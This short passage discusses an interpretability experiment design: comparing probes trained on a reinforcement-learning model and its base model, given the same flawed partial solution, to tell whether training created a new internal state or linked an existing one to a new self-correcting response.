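A model trained with reinforcement learning writes different text from its base model, so their activations would differ even if the training had created no new internal states. A researcher could control for this by giving both models the same text, such as a partial solution with a mistake in it, and training a probe on each to detect the mistake. If both probes worked equally well but only the trained model went back to correct the mistake, reinforcement learning had probably connected an existing state to a new response. If only the probe on the trained model worked, reinforcement learning had probably created the state, or at least put it into a form the rest of the network could use.

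If changing that state also changed the trained model's behavior in other tasks, such as reporting its confidence in its answer, the state would be decoupled from any single response, even though reward had strengthened only one.
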